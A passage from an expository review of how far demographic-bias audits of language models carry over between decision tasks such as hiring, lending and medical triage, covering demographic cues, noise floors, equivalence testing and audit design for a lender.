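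Different cues may produce different results partly because the model does not always identify the group from the cue. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. It identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated this, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a name, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from a chat history. A small gap in a name audit may therefore mean that the model seldom identified race from the names, not that it treats races alike. The same doubt applies to Vohra and Ravikiran's null results, which also relied on names.

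Recognition does not fully explain the results either. OLMo2 7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have been responding to the grammar and vocabulary without linking them to race, though the effect on someone who writes in that dialect would be the same.

### What a name signals besides race

A name suggests social class as well as race, according to Tonneau and colleagues, who cite Elder and Hayes's *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) among other work. Keita and colleagues add education and citizenship, and note that results can also depend on how many pieces a model splits a name into. Models usually split rare names into more pieces, so some of what looks like a racial gap may reflect how rare the name is. What a name suggests also depends on where the applicant lives. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026)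 points out that *Jean* is a woman's name in English and a man's in French.

This matters for transfer because different tasks give the model different information about a person. Suppose a name lowers an applicant's chances by 2 points because of the race it suggests and by 3 points because of the income it suggests. A résumé does not list income, so a hiring audit finds a gap of 5 points. A loan file does list it, so the second effect may disappear and leave a gap of 2 points, even though the model's response to race is the same in both tasks.

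Changing only the name can also miss part of a model's bias. Keita and colleagues tested 300 résumés, varying the name, title and pronouns separately from words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". The stereotypically male words raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. The name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the full gap where their effect was detectable. The researchers chose the words to fit stereotypes, so the split may differ among real applicants.

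### The argument for keeping names

Auditors still have good reason to use names, because résumés, loan files and university applications normally include them, while few applicants write to a bank in dialect or state their race in a cover letter. Weeber and colleagues warn that audits using highly explicit cues, which are rare in real conversations, may overstate how much models vary their answers by group.

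Names also have the longest record in discrimination research. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments on racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring across 30 countries. They also cite one experiment with over 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who uses names can therefore compare a model with human employers. Törnberg's 19 models, for example, leaned in the opposite direction from the employers in that experiment.

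These reasons support including names in every audit, but not testing names alone. They are weakest where applicants write at length or where an employer removes names before the model reads the application.

### When the cue changes along with the task

Suppose one auditor changes the names on résumés and finds that a model slightly favours Black applicants, while another changes the dialect of admissions essays and finds a large penalty. The audits differ in both task and demographic cue, so comparing them can't show whether the task caused the difference. Törnberg's two hireability results differ by 33.6 points even though both concern hiring.

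Different results from different cues are therefore not evidence that a gap fails to transfer between tasks. The gap found with names might reappear in admissions if the auditor used names there, and the dialect penalty might appear in hiring. The different results also don't show which cue better measures the model's racial bias, because the model may be responding to the class that names suggest and to the grammar of the dialect.

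A model that passes a name-based audit has been cleared only for decisions in which names are its main signal of race. If an employer starts using the same model to score cover letters, the task has not changed, but applicants' dialect can now affect the scores, and the audit did not test for that.

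## How to measure task dependence without mistaking noise for bias

Even when an auditor keeps the cue and the format the same, two tasks can appear to differ by chance, because every group gap is an estimate. Suppose a model favours women by 4 points in hiring and by 2 points in lending, and each figure has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.5 points. The hiring gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is statistically significant, while the lending gap is not. An auditor might conclude that the bias exists in hiring but not in lending. That is a claim about the difference between the two gaps, which neither test examined:

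- difference = 4 − 2 = 2 points
- standard error of the difference = √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so these results give no reason to think that the tasks differ.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, the advantage for Black applicants was significant in hiring but not in triage, before correction for multiple comparisons. However, the difference between the two advantages is 0.044 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.004 to 0.092, so it could be zero. The lending estimate is more precise and does differ from the triage estimate (interval for the difference 0.008 to 0.076), although this result is borderline after correcting for the three possible pairs of tasks.

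### A measure for each sense of transfer

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| The gap keeps its sign and size | Group-by-task interaction: the gap in one task minus the gap in another |
| The same items produce the largest gaps | Correlation of item-level gaps within one model |
| Models keep their order | Rank correlation of the models' gaps in two tasks |
| A pass in one task justifies a pass in another | Predicted range for the new task, or an equivalence test in it |

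The table has no row for coverage because statistics about the listed categories can't show whether a category is missing from the list. Checking coverage requires searching for unlisted categories in the new task.

For an item-level correlation, the auditor measures the gap for each occupation, scenario or statement in both tasks, as Sivakumar and colleagues did with 40 occupations. The correlation ignores the average gap, so it can be perfect even if a model favours women in one task and men in the other. Noise also weakens it:

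- observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in task 1 × reliability in task 2)

Reliability is the share of variation between items that isn't noise. An auditor can estimate it by running each task twice. If half the variation in each task is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 between two tasks will look like 0.4.

*Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) used 29 statements about gender, region and occupation in three tasks. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, used a scale from 1 to 5 to estimate how many people hold a view, rate an association, and make a recommendation in a high-stakes decision. The item-level correlations between tasks were all between -0.28 and 0.28. With 29 statements, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.37 in either direction to be significant, so these results fit either no relationship or a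 moderate one weakened by noise.

The average gap changed more clearly, from 0.80 points in the estimates of public opinion to about 0.28 in the association ratings and about −0.05 in the decisions. The first two tasks used the same statements word for word, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.28 is good evidence of task dependence. The decisions are harder to interpret because, in 38 of 58 comparisons, at least three of four raters judged that the decision version no longer expressed the original proposition.

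*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used item-level correlations to compare English with Mandarin, pooling all model-scenario pairs. A pooled correlation can be high simply because some models are more biased than others in both languages. Calculating the correlation separately for each model tests whether the same scenarios produce bias in both languages.

Rank correlations between models need many models, and Mekky and colleagues had only eight, too few to settle most of the correlations they reported. Noise can also distort the ranking itself, because random differences don't cancel out when an auditor averages the gaps without their signs, as Lukk does. A model tested on fewer applications will therefore tend to look more biased.

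### One regression for every task

Testing each pair of tasks separately becomes unwieldy with more than a few. A regression can instead split every outcome into parts:

- outcome = task + group + group×task + group×task×model + profile + error

| Term | What it measures | What it means for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How lenient the models are in each task | Nothing, but it stops leniency from looking like bias |
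| Group | The average gap across tasks | The part of the gap that carries over |
| Group×task | How far each task's gap departs from that average | Task dependence in sign and size |
| Group×task×model | How those departures differ between language models | Whether one model's task dependence applies to another |
| Profile | The strength of each application | Nothing, because matched versions share it |
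| Error | Random variation between answers | The noise in every other estimate |

If the group term is 3 points and the group×task terms are +1 for hiring and −1 for lending, the gap is 4 points in hiring and 2 in lending. A regression that covers several language models should also include terms for model and for group×model. The group×model term captures differences in bias between models that persist across tasks, and a stable ranking of models requires such differences. Without this term, the regression would attribute them to group×task×model.

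An auditor who cares only about hiring and lending can estimate one group×task figure for each. To draw conclusions about an untested task, the auditor has to treat the tested tasks as a sample from a larger set and estimate how much the gap varies across that set. This variation is modeled as a random effect, whose standard deviation measures task dependence.

### Five tested tasks and a sixth

Suppose a model's gaps in five tasks are +4, +3, +1, 0 and −3 points, each with a standard error of 1. The average is 1 point. The gaps vary more than chance would explain, so the auditor first removes the part due to chance:

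- variance of the five gaps = (9 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 16) / 4 = 7.5
- variance between tasks = 7.5 − 1² = 6.5, a standard deviation of about 2.5 points
- variance of the average = 7.5 / 5 = 1.5
- 95% range for a sixth task = 1 ± 3.18 × √(6.5 + 1.5), or about −8 to +10 points

The multiplier of 3.18 comes from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of tasks. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009), Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed this range for combining medical studies, where researchers often report only the average effect. Here the 95% interval for the average gap is about −2 to +4 points, but an employer or bank will use the model in one particular task, whose gap could be much larger.

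Testing more applicants in the same five tasks would not narrow the range. Even if the five gaps had no chance error, it would still run from about −8.5 to +10.5. Testing more tasks would narrow it, to about −4.5 to +6.5 with 20 tasks and about −4 to +6 with an unlimited number, assuming the same underlying variation. If the largest acceptable gap were 4 points, no number of audits on other tasks could clear this model for a new one, because its true gap varies too much from task to task.

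Five tasks give a poor estimate of how much the gap varies, so five similar gaps would not settle the matter either. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, note that the conventional calculation for the average treats the variance between studies as known, which may be inappropriate when there are few studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the t multiplier is only an ad hoc allowance for this uncertainty. The formula also assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, and it applies only to a task that resembles the tested ones, so gaps measured on five kinds of office hiring are weak evidence about the gap in parole decisions.

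In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) suggest also reporting the share of comparable settings where the effect would be large enough to matter. In this example, the gap would reverse in about 35% of tasks and exceed 4 points in either direction in about one in seven. Those shares are as uncertain as the estimates behind them, but easier to act on than a range.

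Even a larger sample of tasks can leave the direction of bias on a new task uncertain. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, gave Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions to six decision models and fitted a regression in which each decision had its own gender gap. Perplexity's model favoured women by an average of 0.08 in log odds, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.120. That interval implies a standard deviation between decisions of about 0.17, part of which may be noise. The gap on a new decision of the same kind could then range from about −0.26 to +0.42. If the model approved men half the time, it would approve women between 44% and 60% of the time. The model clearly favours women on average, but a user can't tell from that average which gender the next decision will favour.

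### How often a model changes its own answer

Some audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when the auditor changes the cue. Flip rates differ between tasks even without any bias. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each, unchanged, and compared every pair of answers. The decision to send a patient to intensive care changed in 2.2% of pairs, and the decision to flag caution about controlled drugs changed in 17.9%, which are the noise floors for the two decisions. An auditor who had swapped the patient's race between runs could have mistaken this eightfold difference for task dependence.

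Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an auditor can't borrow one model's floor for another. Subtracting the floor is not enough either. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

- expected flip rate = average of the two groups' floors + (difference in the probability of "yes")²

Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 60% of women in one task, and 0% of men and 10% of women in another, a gap of 10 points in both. If the chance of approval within each task depends only on gender, the expected flip rate is 50% in the first task and 10% in the second. Bias adds 1 point to each rate, and the rest is noise. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, nor is a difference in flip rates evidence that bias differs between tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a test that accounts for the direction of the flips,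 such as McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used for their religion result.

### Six groups compared with two runs

Noise is easier to misjudge when an audit covers several groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models profiles of invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, changing the name on each profile to signal six groups: white, Black and Hispanic men and women. For each profile, they measured the spread, the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. In an early draft, they compared the average spread with the typical difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial bias.

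They later proved that most of that ratio would appear with no bias at all. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x, and suppose that it is the same for every group. The chance that all k scores are at or below x is F(x)^k, and the chance that all are above it is (1 − F(x))^k. Otherwise x lies between the lowest and highest scores. Adding up that probability over every possible x gives the average spread:

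- expected spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

An extra score can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it, so the gap will on average be larger for six scores than for two. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, a ratio of 2.25. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of applications at random, two versions of an application will get different decisions 18% of the time, but six versions will not all get the same decision 47% of the time. An auditor who tests two groups in lending and six in hiring could therefore find more apparent bias in hiring even if the model is unbiased.

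The corrected test compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six draws of noise, taken from repeated runs of the same prompts. With this correction, the spread across groups exceeded the noise floor in 10 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, down from 32.

### Why the two tests disagreed

The benchmark contains 7,909 decisions by Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and by Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked for a direct decision, step-by-step reasoning or a simulated panel discussion, or gave the model the option to request more information. One served as a control for prompt length. Morla and colleagues compared the spread with the corrected noise floor. They also ran a randomization test, shuffling the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checking how often the group averages were as far apart as in the real data.

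Of the 34 combinations, the table shows every one that was significant on at least one test. A ratio of 1 means the spread is what noise would produce. The p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| Model, task and prompt | Spread / noise floor | Randomization p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reasoning | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 |
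| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |

No combination was significant on both tests, because they detect different things. If a model scores one group 2 points lower for every applicant, and its scores vary at random by more than that, the spread for each applicant barely changes. The randomization test can detect the 2 points because it averages over 24 applicants. If a model favours a different group for each applicant, the spread widens but the group averages stay close together. That could be a real form of unfairness, but the two wide spreads here are weak evidence of it because Llama repeated its answers almost exactly for many profiles, which made its noise floor unstable.

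The floor may also be too high elsewhere. A group effect can only widen the expected spread, so the ratio should be about 1 for an unbiased model and higher for a biased one. But the ratio was reliably below 1 in 11 combinations, which suggests that the correction is too large for some of the data and would hide small gaps.

In all four combinations that passed the randomization test, names signalling white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Gaps this small can still matter near a cut-off. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. These rates come from only 24 profiles, each judged twice.

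The lack of significant results in lending and triage doesn't show that the hiring gap is specific to hiring, because hiring had 24 profiles and the other tasks had only 12 each. When Morla and colleagues used only the first 12 hiring profiles, none of the four hiring results remained significant after correction. They estimate that with the hiring data, the test would have a 66% chance of detecting a shift against one group equal to half a standard deviation of the noise. With 12 profiles, the chance would be only 33% to 48%.

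### How to support a claim of no gap

To claim that there is no important gap, an auditor needs an equivalence test like those Vohra and Ravikiran used. Usually this means running two one-sided tests. If the largest acceptable gap is 4 points, one test has to reject a gap of +4 or more, and the other has to reject a gap of −4 or less. Each test has a 5% threshold, which is why the 90% confidence interval has to fit between −4 and +4.

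Suppose a lending audit finds a gap of 1 point. With a standard error of 1, the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 and the model passes. With a standard error of 3, it runs from −3.9 to 5.9 and the model fails, although the gap is not statistically significant in either case. Showing that two tasks have the same gap is harder, because the difference between the gaps includes the noise from both. To estimate that difference as precisely as a single gap, an auditor needs about twice as many applications in each task.

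The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which the auditor should fix in advance and in units that are meaningful for the decision. Zhou tested whether the gap in the decision task was within 0.3 points of zero. The 90% interval ran from −0.3006 to 0.0506, so the test failed by 0.0006 points. It would have passed with a margin of 0.4. Zhou does not claim equivalence, and took the 0.3 from a threshold measured in standard deviations, although the decisions used a scale from 1 to 5.

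One audit can also support a claim of no gap for one outcome but not for another. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decide on treatment, changing only the patient's race and sex. In their larger study, of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Every gap in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within 1 point, and on the 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. The estimates for opioid decisions were much less precise. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in those decisions.

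That smaller study used only six cases. Repeating each case many times makes the result for that case more precise, but it adds no new cases. An exact test on six cases has 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. After correction for the seven comparisons against the white male patient, no gap could be statistically significant, however large.

### Top answers and probabilities

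Ratings and answer probabilities can show small shifts that a yes-or-no answer hides. Suppose that in each of two tasks, a model's probability of answering "yes" is 4 percentage points higher for women than for men. In the first task, the probabilities are 48% for every man and 52% for every woman, so an application that acts on the more likely answer will approve all of the women and none of the men. In the second, they are 80% and 84%, so it will approve everyone. An auditor who recorded only the more likely answers would report a gap of 100 points in the first task and zero in the second, although the difference in probability was the same in both.

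Havinga measured both outcomes in Jev and five open decision models. In the 70 decisions, five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log odds. This difference was mostly not visible in the top answers, since changing the person from a man to a woman altered only 1% to 3.5% of them. Some of Jev's changes were noise, because its top answer also changed for 1.4% of requests when they were repeated identically.

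Other tests showed the opposite effect. Havinga gave the models short phrases that held no clue to the child's gender and asked who had written them. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59% relative to "boy", but chose "girl" in 89% of the answers that named one of the two. In a moral dilemma about preventing a nuclear apocalypse, Jev rated harassing a man as more acceptable than harassing a woman, by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale when Havinga averaged over the probabilities and by 4.5 points in the top answers.

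Havinga concludes that auditors should read a model's output the same way as the application that uses it. This rule is right for approving a model, because applicants receive decisions, not probabilities. Probabilities are more useful for comparing tasks, because a gap in top answers depends on how many cases happen to fall near the cut-off.

The application may also ignore answers below a confidence threshold, as the makers of these models recommend. Havinga applied such a filter to BBQ questions about gender whose text does not settle the answer. IBM's granite-switch named a person in 347 answers, and 76% of those matched the stereotype. The filter kept 212 of these answers, and 85% of the ones it kept matched the stereotype. The number of stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180 while their share rose, so the filter appears to reduce bias or worsen it depending on which figure an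 auditor reports.

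## Audit designs that keep working when the task changes

Suppose a consumer lender wants to use a language model that has already passed a hiring audit. The employer's auditor changed the names on résumés, asked for yes-or-no decisions and found gaps of less than 1 percentage point by race and sex. For the lender, the model will approve or deny loan applications using a form with the applicant's income, debts and address and a paragraph on what the loan is for. The lender has 2,000 past applications for testing and will accept no group gap above 3 percentage points.

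The lender can reuse the auditor's statistical methods and part of the category list, but it needs new evidence for almost everything else. It can gather that evidence through separate checks, each testing a different reason the hiring result might not apply to lending.

### The legal list and a search beyond it

The lender starts with the attributes that credit law protects, including those a New York hiring audit can omit. One of these is religion, which affected Claude's loan decisions.

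The lender then searches its own applications for other factors, such as tone, using a method like the one Arcuschin and colleagues ran in hiring, lending and admissions. For 1,000 applications and 100 candidate factors, they estimate model fees of $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested. Unlike them, the lender should keep factors that the model openly cites, because a penalty for a protected attribute is a problem even when it is stated. It should also change their method by setting a separate significance threshold for the legal list, so that testing 100 speculative factors doesn't make a religion gap harder to detect.

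Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, developed a different kind of search. They fixed the attributes in advance (sex, race and religion) and looked for situations in which those attributes change a model's answers:

1. They wrote a few starting questions with a slot for the attribute, such as "male/female".
2. The model under test answered each version three times.
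3. A second model compared the answers and scored them for bias.
4. A third role, also played by a language model, rewrote or replaced questions. It wrote more on topics that had produced bias and some on new topics.

The score that guided the search was:

- fitness = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

Bias, relevance and acknowledgement are scored from 1 to 5. Relevance is high when the answer should depend on the attribute, as with some medical questions, and acknowledgement is high when the model openly discusses the bias. Refusal is 1 if the difference arose because the model refused to answer for one group. A bias score of 4 with a relevance of 2, an acknowledgement of 1 and no refusal gives 4 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 3.2. If the relevance is 4 instead and the other scores stay the same, the result is 1.6, below the cut-off of 1.8.

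After checking the results by hand, Staab and colleagues kept 407 questions. In one, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to split the shares with two co-founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male founder but an equal third for a female one. For each attribute, the search cost about $150, and testing another model costs about $8. The search used six smaller models, but nine others also gave biased answers to the questions, including three from model families outside the search. The questions can therefore be reused across models.

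A lender could adapt this search to find the kinds of application that need more test cases, such as those from people returning from parental leave. It could not treat the scores as typical rates of bias, because the search selected questions for producing biased answers. Staab and colleagues tested open-ended answers, so using their method for loan decisions is still a proposal.

### A measure and a prompt that fit the loan decision

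*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) defines a use case as a model together with the prompts it will receive. An auditor chooses measures by asking whether the model writes text, classifies cases or recommends items, whether the prompts mention protected attributes, and what the people responsible want to equalize. For example, a lender that wants equal approval rates compares those rates across groups by difference or ratio, while one that wants equal error rates compares how often each group is wrongly denied.

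Error rates are hard to measure in lending because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The gap between matched applications needs no repayment data, so it is the better main measure here.

Bouchard's experiments covered only generated text. Five models each wrote about 25,000 responses to each of five prompt sets, and automated classifiers flagged toxic and stereotyped text. The table shows GPT-4o's results on three of the sets.

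| Prompts | Toxic responses | Stereotyped responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence openings likely to provoke toxic text | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| Sentence openings with low toxicity | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Conversations to summarize | 0.0% | 8.9% |

Bouchard concludes that a benchmark would overstate the toxicity of a summarizing tool and might understate its stereotyping, but the two claims rely on different benchmarks. The benchmark of provocative openings greatly overstates toxicity but comes close on stereotyping, at 8.2% against 8.9%. The same benchmark can therefore estimate one risk well and another badly, and a developer can't tell which without testing the real use.

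Bouchard also writes that results vary more between sets of prompts than between models, but this isn't always true. On the provocative openings, toxicity ranged from 18.1% for GPT-4o to 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a spread of 46 points, while GPT-4o's own rate varied by only 18 points across all five sets.

The lender should include its real instructions, form layout and lending policy in every test. For decision tasks, the best reason to do this comes from hiring, where Karvonen and Marks raised one model's racial gap from 2 points to 11 by adding details about the employer.

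An audit should also check the model's decisions, because its explanation can look fair when its choice does not. Gan and colleagues compared the choice and explanation in each of 7,959 responses to questions about stereotypes and found that the two disagreed in 34.2%. In 2,483 of the 2,723 disagreements, the choice counted as biased and the explanation did not. The question format forced some of these choices, so they don't necessarily mean that the model endorsed the stereotype.

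A lender that uses a model to approve loans may later use it to set credit limits or handle late payments. Boussard, Su and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Model Bias Requires Systematic Probing Across Tasks* that auditors should compare many prompts, several protected attributes and several decision settings within one field. They demonstrate this with three kinds of personalized healthcare advice, and argue that patterns across tasks help predict how a model will behave in new ones. By the same logic, testing approvals, limits and collections together would give the lender a better basis for predicting the model's behavior in a fourth lending task. The healthcare example, however, offers no direct evidence about whether audit results transfer from hiring to lending.

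### More than one cue

The lender's form can reveal a person's group through a name, an address, the wording of the paragraph or an explicit statement. An audit that varies only the name would miss any gap that arises from the other cues. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's loan decisions favoured Muslim over Buddhist applicants by 4.2 points when the application stated their religion, but Buddhist over Muslim applicants by 3.2 points when only the name suggested it. The lender should report the results for each cue separately, since an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

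Cues also differ in strength. When Staab and colleagues replaced explicit labels with names, bias scores fell by about 40% on average.

Using a language model to write the cues saves time, but the added text could be stereotyped or unrealistic. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns of this risk in a system where a model first writes a neutral candidate profile and then adds demographic signals, and it suggests having people review a sample. For the lender, this means checking that an application rewritten to suggest an immigrant applicant doesn't also suggest a less stable job.

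### Noise and planted gaps

The lender measures the noise floor by rerunning its applications unchanged. It cannot reuse the employer's figure, because Bellibatlu and colleagues reran identical patient cases in *Instability Floors* and found that the floor varied widely between decisions and models. If 8% of loan decisions change on an identical rerun and 10% change when the lender alters the name, most of the changes in the altered-name run are noise.

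The share of decisions that change determines how many applications the audit needs. For a small gap between matched pairs:

- standard error ≈ √(share of decisions that change / number of pairs)
- with 2,000 pairs: √(0.10 / 2,000) ≈ 0.7 points
- with 200 pairs: √(0.10 / 200) ≈ 2.2 points

In an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, 2,000 pairs give a 90% interval that extends 1.2 points on either side of the estimate, so the model passes if the measured gap is below about 1.8 points. With 200 pairs, the interval extends 3.7 points on either side, so the model could not pass even with a measured gap of zero.

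A planted control checks the same thing in practice. The lender could take its 2,000 pairs of recorded decisions and switch 60 approvals to denials in one group's versions, which adds a gap of 3 points. If the pairs had no gap before, a standard significance test would detect the planted gap about 96% of the time. With 200 pairs and 6 switched decisions, it would detect the gap only about 22% of the time.

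The lender has to repeat this check for each task because an audit's sensitivity can change with the task. Vohra and Ravikiran initially ranked the same number of applicant sets in each of three tasks, but the smallest gap they could reliably detect was 0.13 positions in lending, 0.23 in triage and 0.25 in hiring.

Instructing the model to be biased, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, tests the whole audit, while switching recorded decisions tests only the calculations. In the six cases where their search missed a hidden bias, the effect was statistically significant but the filter had wrongly classified the factor as openly cited, which showed that the filter needed fixing.

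### After a change of model or prompt

An audit result applies to one version of a model with one prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, a related model without the same reasoning training, on the same loan task. They found the same number of unverbalized biases in each model, but the sets differed. For instance, a preference for formal writing appeared only in Qwen2.5. *Bias Similarity Across Large Language Models* (2024) likewise calls for auditing models individually, after finding that open models often match or outperform proprietary ones on fairness.

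Rerunning every test after each update can take a lot of computation, so Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, asked whether test cases that reveal bias in one model also reveal it in another. They changed words about gender, race or the body in 16,969 sentences from financial news, which gave 125,161 pairs of original and changed sentences. Five models labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and a different label within a pair counted as bias. The label changed in only 0.6% to 6% of pairs, depending on the model, so a random search uses most of its computation on pairs that reveal no bias.

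The three small classifiers shared over 94% of the pairs that revealed bias. To find bias in larger models, the researchers tested pairs in order of how much the probabilities from one classifier, DistilRoBERTa, differed within each pair, starting with the largest difference. The first 20% of pairs revealed 73% of the bias in FinMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with about 20% for a random order. The same ordering did not help with FinGPT, another model of that size, where the first 40% of pairs revealed 6 percentage points less of the bias than a random order would have.

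FinMA and FinGPT shared only 9 revealing pairs, whereas unrelated label changes would produce about 240 by chance. A search guided by one of these models could therefore steer an auditor away from the other's biases. The overlap between classifiers also needs checking, because DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa changed their labels on exactly the same pairs. That is so unlikely for two different models that the researchers may have counted one set of results twice. Some word changes, such as "CEO" to "Assistant", alter the meaning of the sentence, so a new label isn't always evidence of bias.

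After an update, the lender could still start by retesting the applications that revealed bias in the previous version, which would catch old problems quickly. It would also need a fresh random sample to find new problems and estimate the size of the gap. The evidence for starting with known failures comes from a study of news sentiment, which did not test lending decisions.

Another way to save money is to choose each query more carefully. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured how well a model ranks cases within each group:

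- AUC = probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one
- gap = AUC for one group − AUC for the other

For a lender, a positive case could be a borrower who repaid. If the AUC is 0.80 for men and 0.75 for women, the model is worse at telling good from bad risks among women. The method estimates the gap as follows:

1. Query the model on a small, balanced sample.
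2. Train two small language models to imitate its scores. Make the gap as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other.
3. Treat the two gaps as the upper and lower limits of the true one.
4. Query the cases on which the two imitations disagree most, and repeat until the limits are close together.

The method needed 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02 for a model that detects hate speech, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. But the true gaps in the biography task were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap being measured.

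The method also requires each person's group and the correct answer for each case, and training the imitations takes a lot of computing power. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. The method suits an outside auditor whose access to a model is expensive or restricted. The lender in this example has less to gain, because its queries are cheap. Arcuschin and colleagues paid an average of about 0.15 cents per test response. At that rate, testing eight protected categories with two cues each, plus five factors from the search, on 2,000 pairs would take 84,000 responses and cost about $130. Paying people to check the altered applications would probably cost more.

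### Which steps have evidence from several tasks

| Step | Evidence across decision tasks |
|---|---|
| Keep the legal categories | Tested in hiring, lending and admissions by Arcuschin and colleagues |
| Search for further factors | Tested in the same three tasks, with inconsistent results for style |
| Use the deployed prompt and output | Formats compared in hiring, lending and triage by Vohra and Ravikiran; effect of a realistic prompt tested mainly in hiring |
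| Use several cues | Tested in several tasks, but mostly in advice to users |
| Plant a known gap | Tested in loans and in triage, by separate researchers with different methods |
| Measure the noise floor | Tested in hiring, lending and triage by Morla and colleagues |
| Repeat after a change | Model changes tested separately in hiring and loans; reuse of revealing cases tested only on news sentiment |

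None of these researchers ran the whole sequence on one lending system. Combining the steps is a reasoned proposal, and so is setting separate thresholds for the legal list and the search. No one tested whether a model that passes every step then treats real borrowers more equally.

### Coverage, cost and comparability

The costs in the table are model fees only.

| Design | Coverage | Cost | Comparability | Main risk of a false finding |
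|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the hiring audit | Categories and cues used in hiring | None | Good between models in hiring | Clearing a model that is biased in lending |
| Test the legal list on loan applications | Protected attributes | Low | Good if the cases stay the same | Missing style and other unlisted factors |
| Search for situations within fixed attributes | Many situations, few attributes | About $150 per attribute, then $8 per model | Good on the same questions | Mistaking extreme cases for typical ones |
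| Search openly for factors | Widest | About $90 to $550 for one model | Poor, because the factors change | Chance findings and altered content |
| Compare several lending tasks | Listed attributes in more decisions | Rises with each task | Good within lending | More comparisons, so more chance findings |
| Reuse revealing cases | Problems already found | A fraction of a full rerun | Poor for estimating the gap | Missing biases specific to the new model |
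| Choose queries actively | One measure for two groups | Few queries, heavy computing | Good for that measure | Imitations that fit the model badly |
| Combine the layers | Legal list and discovered factors | Highest | Good for the fixed part only | Errors in any layer |

### Blind spots, steering and the need for a stable measure

An automated search can find only the factors that the proposing model suggests. Testing the search with a planted bias can't reveal this weakness, because the auditor already knows which factor to test. Arcuschin and colleagues note that people can add their own candidate factors, so the lender could ask loan officers, borrowers' advocates and a second model for suggestions. It could also compare approval rates among real applicants. If none of the tested factors explains a large difference, the lender would have a reason to keep looking, although the difference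 could also come from differences in income or debt.

An open search also gives the audited firm many chances to influence the result. It could supply applications with few borderline cases, propose harmless factors or stop the search after a favourable result. Hartmann and colleagues warn that companies may audit only the measures on which they do well. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that unrepresentative queries can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. When several auditors pool their results, one who colludes with the model's provider can send fabricated figures to make the model look fair.

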